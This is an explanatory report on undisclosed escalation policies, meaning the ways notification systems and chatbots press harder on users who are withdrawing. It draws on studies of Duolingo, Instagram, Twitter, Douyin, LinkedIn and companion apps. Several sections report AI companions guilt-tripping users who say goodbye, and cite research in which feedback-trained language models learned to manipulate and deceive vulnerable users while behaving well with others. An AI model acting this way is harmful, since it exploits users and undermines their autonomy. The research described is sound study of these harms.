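# Undisclosed escalation policies in systems that steer user attention

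## What is an escalation policy, and when is it undisclosed?

Apps, feeds and chatbots that send unprompted messages need a rule for what to do when a person stops responding. The software can wait longer before the next message, carry on as before, or apply more pressure. An escalation policy is a rule that increases the pressure on a user because the user seems to be leaving. Users rarely learn what the rule is.

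The language-learning app Duolingo sends learners daily practice reminders, many in the voice of a cartoon owl called Duo. In Cursor's *Guilt-tripped by an owl*, a columnist who had moved to Norway described getting them every day, sometimes more often, from an owl that would not take no for an answer. Some of the reminders mention that the user hasn't responded. In *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023) surveyed 80 smartphone users about messages that bothered them, and one reported getting "Hey it's Lily, Duo says you're ignoring him so he's sent me."

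The same thing can happen in seconds with a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) opens with a user who types that it is time to head out. The companion, a chatbot built to act as a friend or partner, replies that it has one more thing to say before the user goes. It could have wished the user a calm and peaceful day, the neutral reply the researchers wrote for their experiments.

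### Terms

An *attention-steering system* is software that influences when, how long or how often a person uses it. The term is neutral and covers both medication reminders and feeds designed to fill an evening. A *disengagement signal* is anything a user does that suggests withdrawal, including doing nothing. *Intensity* is how strongly the system pushes for the user's attention. An *escalation policy* is a rule that raises intensity after disengagement signals, whether people wrote the rule or a model learned it from data. A *back-off policy* lowers intensity instead.

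The *ceiling* is the greatest intensity a policy allows, and the *stop rule* is the condition under which the system stops contacting or pressing the user. One does not imply the other. An app that sends one polite reminder every day for ten years has a low ceiling and no stop rule.

The six dimensions of intensity are frequency, the number of channels, emotional pressure, personalisation, the rewards on offer and the obstacles to leaving. Frequency is the easiest to count. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five AI companion apps and found that one, Linky, sent dozens of notifications a day. A system adds a channel when it follows an unanswered phone notification with an email. Emotional pressure ranges from a plain reminder to a plea. Personalisation is how much a message draws on what the system has stored about its recipient. For *Breaking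 Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions. When one of them travelled to see her human boyfriend, her AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with a person instead.

Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and a second app, Paradot, rewarded users with in-app currency for switching notifications on. Linky also had an obstacle to switching them off, as users had to change at least four settings on two screens. Manikandan, writing for a law journal's blog, describes a larger obstacle in Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, which involved four pages, six clicks and 15 options. *Staying at the Roach Motel*, a 2023 study of newspaper subscriptions in several countries, documents cancellation pages whose layout could lead readers to press the wrong button and accidentally leave the process.

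These six dimensions do not add up to one number. People will disagree, for example, about whether one pleading message a week is more intense than three plain ones a day, so it is safer to describe a policy one dimension at a time. Here, a policy is escalating if any of the six rises after a disengagement signal, even if others fall.

### How clearly does a signal express a wish to leave?

Disengagement signals differ a good deal in what they reveal. From the vaguest to the clearest:

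1. Ignoring one message. The user may be driving, or asleep.
2. Staying silent through several messages, over days or weeks. Loss of interest becomes likelier, but so do illness, exams and holidays.
3. Saying goodbye. This is plain about the present conversation and leaves tomorrow open.
4. Muting notifications or unsubscribing from emails. The user refuses contact and keeps the product.
5. Cancelling a subscription or uninstalling the app. The user gives up something of value, though a few are only saving money or changing phones.
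6. Deleting the account. The user also destroys whatever would make it easy to return.

The third place is open to argument. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that his team studied farewells because a goodbye is a very clear instance of the user wanting to leave the platform. But a goodbye refuses little, since someone who says goodnight to a chatbot usually means to come back, whereas someone who mutes it may not want to hear from it again. Muting ranks higher because the list is ordered by how much the user is refusing as well as how plainly.

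Most people give no explicit signal that they are leaving. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 common farewell expressions. They found one in 23.2% of conversations on the early chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% on the wellness companion Flourish, and 11.8% from an earlier study of loneliness. The rate rose with the length of the conversation and exceeded half among the most engaged users. A system that reacts only to clear signals will therefore miss most departures, and one that reacts to silence will often respond to people who are just busy.

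Users may also want silence from a product they intend to keep. One person surveyed by Alberts and colleagues complained of feeling sad after ignoring an app, and added, "But I WANT to be able to ignore my phone." Another wished he could tell an app to remind him and leave it at that, but the app gave him no way to set that limit.

### Fourteen days of silence

An invented case shows how the policies differ. Ana last opens a language app on a Sunday and then ignores everything it sends for 14 days.

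Under a schedule of rising frequency, the app sends her one reminder a day on days 1 to 3, two a day on days 4 to 7, and three a day from day 8, the third by email. Under a constant schedule, it sends one a day. Under back-off, it sends a reminder on days 1, 2, 4 and 8, doubling the gap each time, and then stops because its stop rule is four unanswered messages in a row. All of these messages have the same text, "It's time for your French lesson."

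The last schedule has the same dates and stop rule as the back-off schedule, and only the wording differs. On day 1, Ana gets the plain reminder (pressure 0). On day 2, she gets a warning that she is forgetting her French (1). On day 4, the mascot is sad that she is ignoring him (2), and on day 8 he tells her that she has obviously given up on him and he won't trouble her again (3). The scores only rank the messages, so a 2 doesn't mean twice as much pressure as a 1.

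| Schedule | Messages, days 1–7 | Messages, days 8–14 | Total | Emotional pressure, first to last message | After day 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising frequency | 11 | 21 | 32 | 0 to 0 | Three a day, no stop |
| Constant | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 to 0 | One a day, no stop |
| Back-off | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 to 0 | Silent since day 8 |
| Sharpening tone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 to 3 | Silent since day 8 |

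By message count, the last two schedules are identical and seem far gentler than the constant one. But the emotional pressure climbs at every step, even as frequency falls from three messages in the first week to one in the second. An observer has to keep the text of each message, as well as its date, to detect this.

The pattern is plausible. The Sun Malaysia reported on a screenshot of a notification that a Duolingo user had posted: "Goodbye, I guess. You're over it, I can tell. I'll stop bothering you." The message appears to end contact, but it is also a reproach. Without the earlier notifications, the screenshot can't prove that the pressure was rising, but it does show that a promise to stop and a high point of emotional pressure can arrive in the same notification.

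Similarly, a cap on the number of notifications limits frequency but not the other five dimensions. Deconstructor of Fun's *Push Notifications*, an unofficial analysis of Duolingo's design, reports that the app's limit is two notifications a day. It distinguishes gentle "routine" reminders from "save" notifications, which the app sends when the user is about to lose something. One save notification arrives at ten in the evening and warns that a 36-day streak (consecutive days with a lesson) will end in ten minutes. The cap allows both kinds.

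### What a provider can keep back

A provider can withhold four things about an escalation policy: its existence, its trigger, its steps and its ceiling. Ana's first schedule illustrates each. She may not know that the policy exists, and may take the growing number of reminders for chance or a bug. She may know that the app reacts to inactivity but not that the trigger is three days without a lesson. She may know the trigger but not the steps, which are two messages a day and then three, including an email. She may also not know the ceiling, which is three messages a day, continuing indefinitely. The ceiling includes the stop rule, or the lack of one, because a stop rule limits how long the messages continue.

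Of the four, the ceiling is the hardest for a user to find out alone. Ana can learn the steps by experiencing them, but to learn the ceiling she has to let the app escalate all the way to it. Even then, she can't tell whether the pressure has reached its limit or only paused.

Disclosure is often partial. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* (2020) explains how software picks each day's reminder from a pool of pre-written ones. The company's engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and scored each text by how many learners went on to complete a lesson. The software favours texts that score well and holds back those a learner has seen recently, because novelty wears off. This discloses a fair amount about how reminders are selected, but not what changes on the tenth day of inactivity, how sharp the tone may become, or when the reminders end.

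Yan's *Push Notifications*, a survey of industry practice, describes how engineers at Pinterest and Twitter set limits, often called message caps, on how many messages each user gets. Many of the methods come from papers that the companies' own staff published. Other engineers can read those papers, but a Pinterest user can't learn from them what her own weekly limit is or what would raise it. *Policy disclosure* therefore means telling users themselves what triggers escalation, what steps follow, what the maximum is, and when the system stops.

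### Nudges, dark patterns and engagement optimisation

The nudge is the first of three older ideas that overlap with escalation policies. Alberts and colleagues trace it to a proposal for steering people "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", typically for their own good. A nudge arranges a single choice, whereas an escalation policy is a rule for a whole sequence of messages, each of which could pass as a nudge if a user saw it alone.

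Well-intentioned steering can still be unwelcome. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, a 2025 paper, presents an assistant that sends people notifications to encourage or discourage what they are doing, with a suggestion for getting back to work when they are distracted. The prompt for its language model begins with an instruction to act as a friendly mother figure. Alberts and colleagues identified "mothering" as one of four unwanted tactics from their participants' complaints, though only 8% of the people they surveyed brought it up.

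A dark pattern is, roughly, an interface design that leads people to act against their own wishes or interests for the provider's benefit. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merged ten existing lists into 64 types. The type most similar to escalation is nagging, which *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) defines by repeated, persistent requests across several interactions. But nagging doesn't have to escalate. Ana's constant schedule is a fair example of nagging that doesn't, while the schedule with the sharpening tone escalates in only four messages.

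Gray, Mildner and Gairola (2023) point out in *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* that research on dark patterns has mostly looked at single screens, and they instead follow the patterns through a user's whole journey. *Deception by Design*, a 2026 audit of a McDonald's ordering kiosk, similarly traces whether patterns accumulate, repeat or escalate from screen to screen. An escalation policy is similar, but it increases pressure in response to the user's withdrawal, whereas pressure from a kiosk can increase simply because the customer has reached a later screen.

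Whether an escalation policy is a dark pattern depends on the definition. Rauh and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern if it benefits the designer at the user's expense, whatever anyone intended. Under that definition, telling users about the policy would matter only if it changed how they fared. Alberts and colleagues include in their definition mechanisms or goals that the user "is unaware of or did not consent to", and they exempt tools that people knowingly use to keep themselves to a goal. Under their definition, secrecy can help make a design a dark pattern.

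Engagement optimisation, the broadest of the three, means adjusting a product so that people use it more. It need not involve escalation, and it can even reduce the number of messages. According to Yan, Pinterest's system cut notification volume by 6 to 24% while use of the site went up. It also moved emails away from the most active users and towards people active on only one to three days in the past 28. A difference between groups is not in itself an escalation policy. But if the same person gets more email after dropping from the most active group to the less active one, the system is escalating, even if nobody at the company meant to write such a rule.

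*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, a 2026 study, describes attention-capture dark patterns as those that maximise time, visits or interactions "against the person's will". This condition helps distinguish them from ordinary optimisation. A provider can seldom observe a person's will directly, so its best evidence is signals of disengagement. Under an escalation policy, the system responds to those signals by trying harder to keep the person engaged.

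Whether a system may press harder on people because they are withdrawing is a separate question from whether its provider must tell them how far it will go. A companion app's settings could state that it will plead with anyone who tries to delete it, and the pleading might still be wrong. A medication reminder could move from a chime to a phone call after two missed doses without the provider having explained the rule. Some patients would be grateful for the call but still feel that someone should have told them about the rule.

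## How does a system come to press harder on users who are leaving?

Some companies write their escalation policies by hand. A marketer decides that someone who stops opening an app will get a reminder on day two, an email on day five and a discount on day ten, and an engineer programs that sequence. At other companies, nobody writes the rule. An algorithm learns from past results whom to contact and how, or engineers train a language model on some measure of engagement or approval. The system comes to press harder on departing users because pressure scored well in training, and the people who built it may not know that it has an escalation policy.

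### Ladders that somebody wrote

A hand-written policy is a sequence of messages, each with a trigger such as a number of days without activity. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) describes how marketing teams traditionally build one. They sort users by demographics or past behaviour, then schedule messages by intuition or after a few A/B tests (experiments that give randomly chosen groups different versions). The pressure need not rise with each message. According to Growth Dives' *20 days of emotional blackmail from Duolingo*, a newsletter article by a marketer, the usual advice for a new user is to start with about one email a day for three or four days, then slow to one every second day for a week.

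The marketer also logged 24 emails from Duolingo in 20 days, with never more than two in one day. Twelve arrived in the first six days, after which the rate fell from two a day to just under one. But the tone became more pressing. Early emails mostly promoted streaks, the next ones offered quick three-minute lessons, and later subject lines asked whether she was done with learning or warned that her skills were getting mouldy. On day 8 Duolingo wrote that the reminders didn't seem to be working, then sent no emails for three days. It sent a similar announcement on day 18 and paused for one day.

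This is an anecdote about one inbox, and we can't tell from it whether a person set the two pauses, an algorithm chose them, or two unrelated campaigns happened to overlap. The emails also change over the years. A friend of the marketer kept a similar log in 2022 and found repeated appeals to keep the owl happy, which had disappeared by the second log.

Someone inside the company can look up the final step of a hand-written escalation policy, but even the staff may have to run a learned policy to find out how far it escalates.

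### How Duolingo's bandit picks a reminder

Duolingo chooses its phone reminders with a bandit, a type of learning system that picks repeatedly from the same options and gradually favours those that succeed. The options are pre-written reminders, called templates, and a template succeeds when the user completes a lesson. Before Duolingo built this system, the app picked templates at random.

Yancey and Settles described the algorithm in a 2020 paper as a "sleeping, recovering" bandit. It works in four steps.

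1. *Eligibility.* Some templates suit only some learners, such as those who have placed a wager on their streak, and some can go out only on Mondays. A template that doesn't fit is "asleep" for that learner on that day.
2. *Scoring.* The software compares how often learners practised after one template with how often the same type of learner practised after others. Without this comparison, a template reserved for people with long streaks would look excellent, because those people practise whatever the app sends.
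3. *Recovery.* The penalty on a recently seen template fades as the days pass. Duolingo spaces the repeats using the same forgetting curve with which it models how people forget words.
4. *Choice and reward.* The software sends a template, usually a high-scoring one, and records whether it worked. In the data that Duolingo released with the paper, the recorded outcome is whether the learner responded within two hours.

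The recovery step can be written as a formula:

adjusted score = s − γ × 2^(−d/h)

Here s is the template's ordinary score, d is the number of days since the learner last saw it, γ is the penalty immediately after use, and h is the number of days the penalty takes to halve. If s is 0.05, γ is 0.04 and h is 10 days, the adjusted score is 0.01 just after use, 0.03 after ten days and 0.04 after twenty. A template that worked well yesterday can therefore score lower than a mediocre one that the learner hasn't seen for a month.

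The bandit raised daily active users by 0.5% and new-user retention (the share who keep coming back) by 2%. These percentages are small, but Duolingo counted tens of thousands of new learners who returned to their lessons.

The software could come to press harder as a learner withdraws, even though none of the four steps requires it. Suppose the writers add a template saying that a week has gone by, eligible after seven silent days, and a mournful one, eligible after ten. If each outscores the plain reminder among the learners who qualify for it, the bandit will send first one and then the other. People wrote the templates separately, and the eligibility rules and scores put them in order. The recovery step adds to the effect because each plain reminder makes the next one less likely, so a learner who stays silent long enough will receive the rest of the templates in the pool. Duolingo hasn't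 reported this kind of escalation.

The writers still limit how strong the tone can get, since the bandit can only send sentences from the pool. They have less control over side effects. If a learner reads a guilt-inducing reminder, does a lesson within the hour and switches off all reminders two days later, the reminder still counts as a success under the two-hour measure.

### Click models and uplift models

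Duolingo's bandit algorithm chooses the text of a reminder that the user will get anyway. Whether to contact the user at all is a separate decision that depends heavily on what the company predicts.

In 2022 Meta described how Instagram handled a daily notification listing stories a user could watch. Engineers had been using a click model to estimate how likely a person was to tap each notification, and dropping those with low estimates. Click rates went up, but a large share of the notifications went to people who were already quite active on Instagram, many of whom would have watched the stories anyway.

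The engineers replaced the click model with an uplift model. For each user it estimates the difference that sending makes:

uplift = P(active if Instagram sends) − P(active if Instagram doesn't send)

No one can observe both terms of this subtraction for the same notification. Meta therefore ran an experiment in which software dropped each eligible notification with a probability of 50%, and trained a neural network on the results. The system now ranks notifications by estimated uplift and sends only the top share. Instagram sent substantially fewer digests with this system than with the click model, and engagement did not decline.

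Switching from click models to uplift models was an improvement for most people, but it also moved messages towards users whose next visit was uncertain. In an invented example, user A opens an app on 90% of days without a message and 92% of days with one. User B opens it on 10% of days without a message and 18% with one. If clicks follow visits, a click model ranks A first, at 92% against 18%. An uplift model ranks B first, because a message adds eight percentage points for B and only two for A. If B used to behave like A, she would have received more messages as she withdrew, even though nobody wrote a rule to send more messages to users who were leaving.

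The calculation so far leaves out the risk that a message will lead the user to switch off notifications, which would close the channel to the company. Let q be that risk and V the number of future visits the channel would have produced. Sending a message then increases expected visits only if its uplift is greater than q × V. If the risk is 0.5% and the channel would have produced 20 visits, the expected loss is 0.005 × 20 = 0.10 visits.

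| User | Future visits from the channel | Gain from one message | Expected cost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| B | 20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| B, closer to leaving | 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | +0.06 |

With 20 future visits at stake, the company does better to leave both users alone. But if B's channel is worth only four visits, the loss from messaging her falls to 0.02, and messaging her becomes worthwhile again. The break-even point for B is 16 visits. As she gets closer to leaving, the company has fewer future visits to lose and so less reason to hold back.

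The example holds B's uplift at eight points throughout, which is generous because messages usually work less well on people who have lost interest. If her uplift fell to one point, the message would be a net loss even with four visits at stake. Rising irritation could also cancel the gain, since a risk of 2% would bring the expected loss back up to 0.08. The company's gain from pressing therefore depends on whether the message's effect or the value of the relationship falls faster. Both may be close to zero for someone who left long ago, and a well-calibrated system would stop messaging them. The users most exposed to pressure are probably those still deciding whether to leave.

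### Twitter's several-day plan

To estimate V, a company needs a model of how today's message changes tomorrow's behaviour. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for Twitter. The paper explains that a system that counts only the next open will always send, because a notification that arrives has some chance of being opened and one that is never sent has none. Companies usually restrain such systems with caps and thresholds that engineers tune by hand.

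The Twitter model tracks each user's streak, the number of notifications in a row that the user has opened or ignored. Three opens in a row give a streak of +3, and one ignored notification then resets it to −1. O'Brien and colleagues used past data to estimate how far people's open rates rose above or fell below their usual level at each streak value. Open rates were lower after ignored notifications. Some of that is coincidence (a person might ignore everything on weekdays and open everything at weekends), so the model includes a factor, κ, for the share of the effect that the researchers assumed was causal.

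A standard method for planning ahead then gives the sending rule. Let P be the chance that the user opens this notification, W(s) the value of all future opens at the current streak s, and γ a discount that makes later opens count for less. Write s⁺ for the streak after an open and s⁻ for the streak after one more ignored message. Rearranged, the condition for sending is:

P × [1 + γ(W(s⁺) − W(s⁻))] > γ(W(s) − W(s⁻))

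A notification should go out when the expected benefit of an open, including the better streak that follows, outweighs the damage from being ignored once more. Twitter calculated the thresholds in advance and stored, for each of six types of user and each streak, the lowest predicted open rate that justifies sending a notification.

The right side of the rule matters most for someone who is leaving. A third ignored message may substantially lower the open rate of a user who has ignored two. But if the open rate has reached its floor after twenty ignored messages, a twenty-first can't lower it. W(s) and W(s⁻) are then nearly equal, the right side shrinks towards zero, and almost any notification qualifies. This is user B's situation again, and here it follows from the equations of a system whose designers wanted to send less. The result depends on the open rate levelling off. The equation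 also leaves out the risk that a user switches off notifications altogether, and including it would raise the right side again.

Twitter tested several versions of the planning system on live users for 33 days, comparing them with its existing hand-tuned thresholds. The best version sent 5.79% fewer notifications, raised the open rate by 7.96% and increased daily active users by 0.20%. Two versions with a higher κ sent about 13% fewer notifications and slightly reduced daily activity. Twitter also tested sending everything up to the daily cap. This increased notifications by 16.78% and cut the open rate by 11.97%, but raised daily active users by 0.41%. When the cap was raised by two, daily active users rose by 0.50%.

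Measured by daily users alone, the crudest policy beat every version of the planning system. O'Brien and colleagues preferred the planning system because they also cared about open rates and how many people kept notifications on. That number barely changed in any group, but people turn notifications off so rarely that 33 days may be too short to detect harm; Meta once ran a notification experiment for a full year.

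### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems leave more of the decision to the model. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that LinkedIn put into service. For each candidate notification, the model has three options: send a push, show a quiet badge on the app icon, or do nothing. Its inputs include the time since the person's last visit, so it can learn to contact people more or less often when they have been away. The rewards are predicted clicks and actual visits, with a penalty for notification volume. In a week-long test on 2% of users, sessions rose by 0.72% and notifications fell by 1.68% compared with LinkedIn's previous learned system.

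A *decision transformer*, the kind of model LinkedIn uses, learns from past sequences which actions tended to precede which results. Engineers then specify the result they want, and the model produces actions to match. LinkedIn's team typically set the target at around the 70th percentile of results in the data. When they set a higher target for the click rate, the click rate rose. The strength of the policy is therefore partly a setting that staff can increase without retraining the model.

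ByteDance's system for Douyin, a Chinese video app with over a billion users, also schedules itself. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that one component picks the next moment to consider a push, a second decides whether to send it, and a third filters out unpromising requests. The system has no fixed message quota. Hard-coded rules block a new push for minutes, rather than hours, after the last one or after the user has opened the app.

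The reward used to train Douyin's model explains much about whom the model contacts. The model earns its positive reward when a user becomes active, and the remaining reward for that period is then zero, so pushes are valuable only for people who haven't yet appeared. Zhang and colleagues found that for usually active users who were still absent, the share of proposed pushes that the system approved rose above its baseline through the day and peaked in the evening. For absent users who were rarely active, the share fell below the baseline in the evening.

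The model has learned an escalation policy, at least within a single day. It puts more pressure on users who normally turn up but have gone silent, and less on silent users who rarely turn up. This matches the arithmetic for wavering and long-gone users, and ByteDance's engineers present it as evidence that the model is behaving sensibly.

By the company's own measures, users were better off on average. In a 14-day test, active days rose by 0.28% and the number of users revoking notification permission fell by 1.91%. The share of users getting more than 30 pushes a day dropped by 9.30%, though some still get more than 30. The reward subtracts a penalty for revoked permissions, multiplied by a weight, λ. A lower λ makes losing a user's permission count for less. Engineers can change λ while the system is running, and the users receiving the notifications can't see its value.

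Instagram now uses models to determine who gets a notification, when it arrives and what it contains, according to a 2025 Meta post. Engineers train the models on clicks and other measures such as time spent. A newer layer lowers the score of any notification that resembles recent ones. If the author and the format each carry a penalty of 0.5, a notification that repeats both keeps a quarter of its score. Meta reports fewer notifications and a higher click rate. It also plans to strengthen the penalty as a person receives more notifications. This would be a form of back-off, but it would depend on how many notifications the person has received rather than on whether she has ignored them.

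Meta hopes eventually to have language models rephrase notifications as well. At Duolingo, an employee had to have written and approved even the most emotional message. Rephrasing by a language model would remove that limit.

Autonomous marketing agents, software that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, already come close to this. Jeunen and colleagues at Aampe, which sells such agents, studied 8.8 million users of a delivery app over 11 months. The users had all been inactive for a set period, so every message in the trial followed a disengagement signal. The agents assembled each message from parts that marketers had written, including different tones of voice, and chose the timing, frequency and channel (push notification, email or text message). Marketers supervised and refreshed the material for the first four months, and the agents ran alone for the last seven.

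Compared with the app's ordinary messaging, the agents increased the number of days on which people opened the app from a notification by 65.3% in the supervised period and by 57% afterwards. Purchases and similar actions rose by only 0.3% and then 0.2%, and the second figure is within the margin of error. An agent that learned mainly from opens would have been strongly rewarded for continuing, despite the small gain in sales. Jeunen and colleagues measured these averages but did not track how pressure on an individual changed over months of silence, so their results cannot show whether the agents followed an escalation policy.

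### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

A chatbot writes its own messages, whereas a notification system chooses among existing ones. Any behavior that the chatbot's training rewards can therefore appear in any sentence it writes, including its reply to a goodbye.

The clearest early case is Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters and companions. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model to predict which replies would keep a conversation going. The chatbot generated four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

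The labels were generated automatically from old conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back and as unengaging if the user did not. The last reply before a user left was therefore always labeled unengaging, however good it was. Suppose someone types that it's time for bed. "Sleep well" is a kind answer and usually ends the conversation, so the training data will mostly mark it as unengaging. A reply that asks one more question will be marked as engaging more often. Irvine and colleagues did not study farewells, but a reward model trained on these labels is likely to rank the question higher. De Freitas and colleagues later audited how companion apps respond to farewells, though transcripts alone can't show whether this kind of training produced the responses.

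Chai's best models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A separate 30-day test compared three reward models with no reward model. The one that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. Another, which predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a different one, lengthened them by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. The third combined both signals and raised retention the most, by 30.3%. Keeping users in a conversation is evidently different from getting them to come back the next month, since the model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least.

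Training a system to win users' approval can also be risky. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users where doing so earned good feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The experiment shows that a model can learn to press only certain users without being instructed to, though it can't show how often this happens to real people. Such training could also teach a model to respond to signs that a user wants to leave, and a tester who never showed those signs would see nothing wrong.

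Training on real users' approval has since produced a model that, rather than clinging to users, tended to end conversations before they had finished. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes training a model partly to earn Love reactions, the heart that users can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies get one. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but the share of its replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. In one example, even a more lightly trained version answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

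People often give a heart as they sign off, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Meta's labels therefore favoured the last reply in a conversation, and a model trained on them learned to say goodbye. Chai's labels penalised the last reply, so a model could score better by keeping users from leaving. Neither company wrote a rule about departing users. Han and colleagues treated the goodbyes as a fault to correct, but they also list retention and engagement among the signals they would like to optimise next, which could train a model to hold on to users instead.

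More recent evidence suggests which behaviors a reward for longer conversations might encourage. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience were also associated with longer conversations. Neither finding proves that the messages kept people there, since someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will write to it a lot anyway. But a reward model like Chai's learns from this kind of correlation. It gives a reply a high score if users tended to keep writing after similar replies, whether or not those replies were the reason they stayed.

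## Does pressing harder bring people back, and what does it cost?

To learn whether pressure keeps people using a product, a company has to withhold it from some users at random and compare them with the rest. Companies routinely run experiments like this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. According to the paper, a platform with more than ten million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Over two weeks, extra messages tend to raise activity. There is much less evidence about longer periods, the results are more mixed, and hardly any of them come from experiments that begin when a user starts to withdraw.

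### A year of fewer Facebook notifications

The best-known evidence against pressing harder comes from Facebook. In a year-long experiment, its data scientists sent one group of users only a few notifications, picked for relevance. That group's usage fell at first, then gradually rose, and by the end they were using Facebook more than the comparison group.

*Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post, quotes the data scientists' explanation. They had suspected that the trade-off between satisfaction and usage was avoidable, and concluded that people who are disturbed less come back more on their own, though the habit takes a long time to form. The quoted passages give the direction of each change but not the size of any change, and they omit how many people took part and how many notifications each group received. They also don't separate people who used Facebook every day from those who were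 drifting away, the group that matters most here.

The experiment also changed two things at once. Users got fewer notifications, and the ones they got were those a model predicted they would rate five out of five. People may have come back because they got fewer notifications, or because they learned that a Facebook notification was now worth opening. The difference could also come from the comparison group, which kept receiving every notification. If people in that group gradually paid less attention and used Facebook less, the group with fewer notifications would show higher usage by comparison, even if its own habits hadn't changed.

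Reversals like this one are unusual. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider them a common problem and thought published work overstates how often they happen because a reversal makes a better story. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none.

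Pinterest provides the most direct counterexample. For more than a year, it tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new. Daily active users rose by 7% soon after the test began, and the gain later shrank to 2.5% but never disappeared. Stopping the test early would have led Pinterest to overestimate the lasting benefit nearly threefold.

The reversals that do occur cluster in a few areas, including changes to the quality or relevance of what people see. In another Facebook experiment, engineers switched off several quality filters, including the one against clickbait, for a random group. After a month that group was more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. The notification experiment probably belongs in the same category, since it raised relevance as well as cutting volume. If so, it is weaker evidence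 about the effect of frequency alone than people usually assume.

Giving up optimisation altogether doesn't benefit a company in the long run either. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms kept some users on feeds ordered mainly by time, without ranking by predicted engagement. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less likely to stay, and the difference lasted for months or years. The ranked feeds contained much besides engagement predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, but it makes it hard to argue that every technique for holding attention eventually backfires.

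### LinkedIn and the people who seldom visit

The Facebook result concerns people who were already receiving plenty of notifications. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) analysed thousands of LinkedIn's experiments for their effect on inequality between members, meaning how unevenly visits and other activity were spread. It found that notifications are a powerful way to bring LinkedIn's least engaged members to the site.

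Their measure is the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income distributions:

A = 1 − [mean of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / [mean of x]

Here x is each person's activity and ε is how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. The index is zero when everyone is equally active. In an invented case with ε = 0.5, one member visits nine times a month and another once. The mean of the square roots of 9 and 1 is 2, and its square is 4. Dividing that by the mean of 5 visits gives 0.8, so the index is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A decision-maker with that ε would give up 20% of all visits to have the rest spread evenly. If notifications raise the second member from one visit to four, the index falls to about 0.04. If they instead raise the first member to sixteen visits, it rises to about 0.26.

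In one of the experiments, LinkedIn began sending new members one or two notifications in their first week, encouraging them to build a network. Many had previously received none. Average engagement rose and inequality fell, because the messages mostly helped members most at risk of dropping off. Another experiment also reduced inequality by bundling notifications for very active members, so that someone whose post attracted 55 reactions no longer received 55 alerts. A third, which alerted job seekers within minutes of a suitable vacancy, raised engagement most among members with weak professional networks. LinkedIn multiplied the figures for that last test by a random number to keep them confidential, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

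The two companies' findings are reasonably consistent. Sending one or two messages a week to people who previously got none can help, even if sending more to people who already get many does harm. Meta reported a compatible result from Instagram, where choosing recipients by uplift cut message volume without lowering engagement.

But LinkedIn's results are weaker support for escalation than they first appear. Newcomers who have never received a message haven't ignored one, so results for them don't show whether pressing harder works. The index also treats low activity as a disadvantage to be corrected, which is reasonable for someone who is missing job openings. But because it doesn't measure what members want, it would show the same improvement if a system pestered people into returning after they had decided to leave, since their activity would rise and the distribution would become more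 equal.

### Trials outside the companies

Academic researchers can't control what Facebook sends, so their trials change what a phone displays. These trials measure effects that companies rarely publish, such as effects on stress and concentration.

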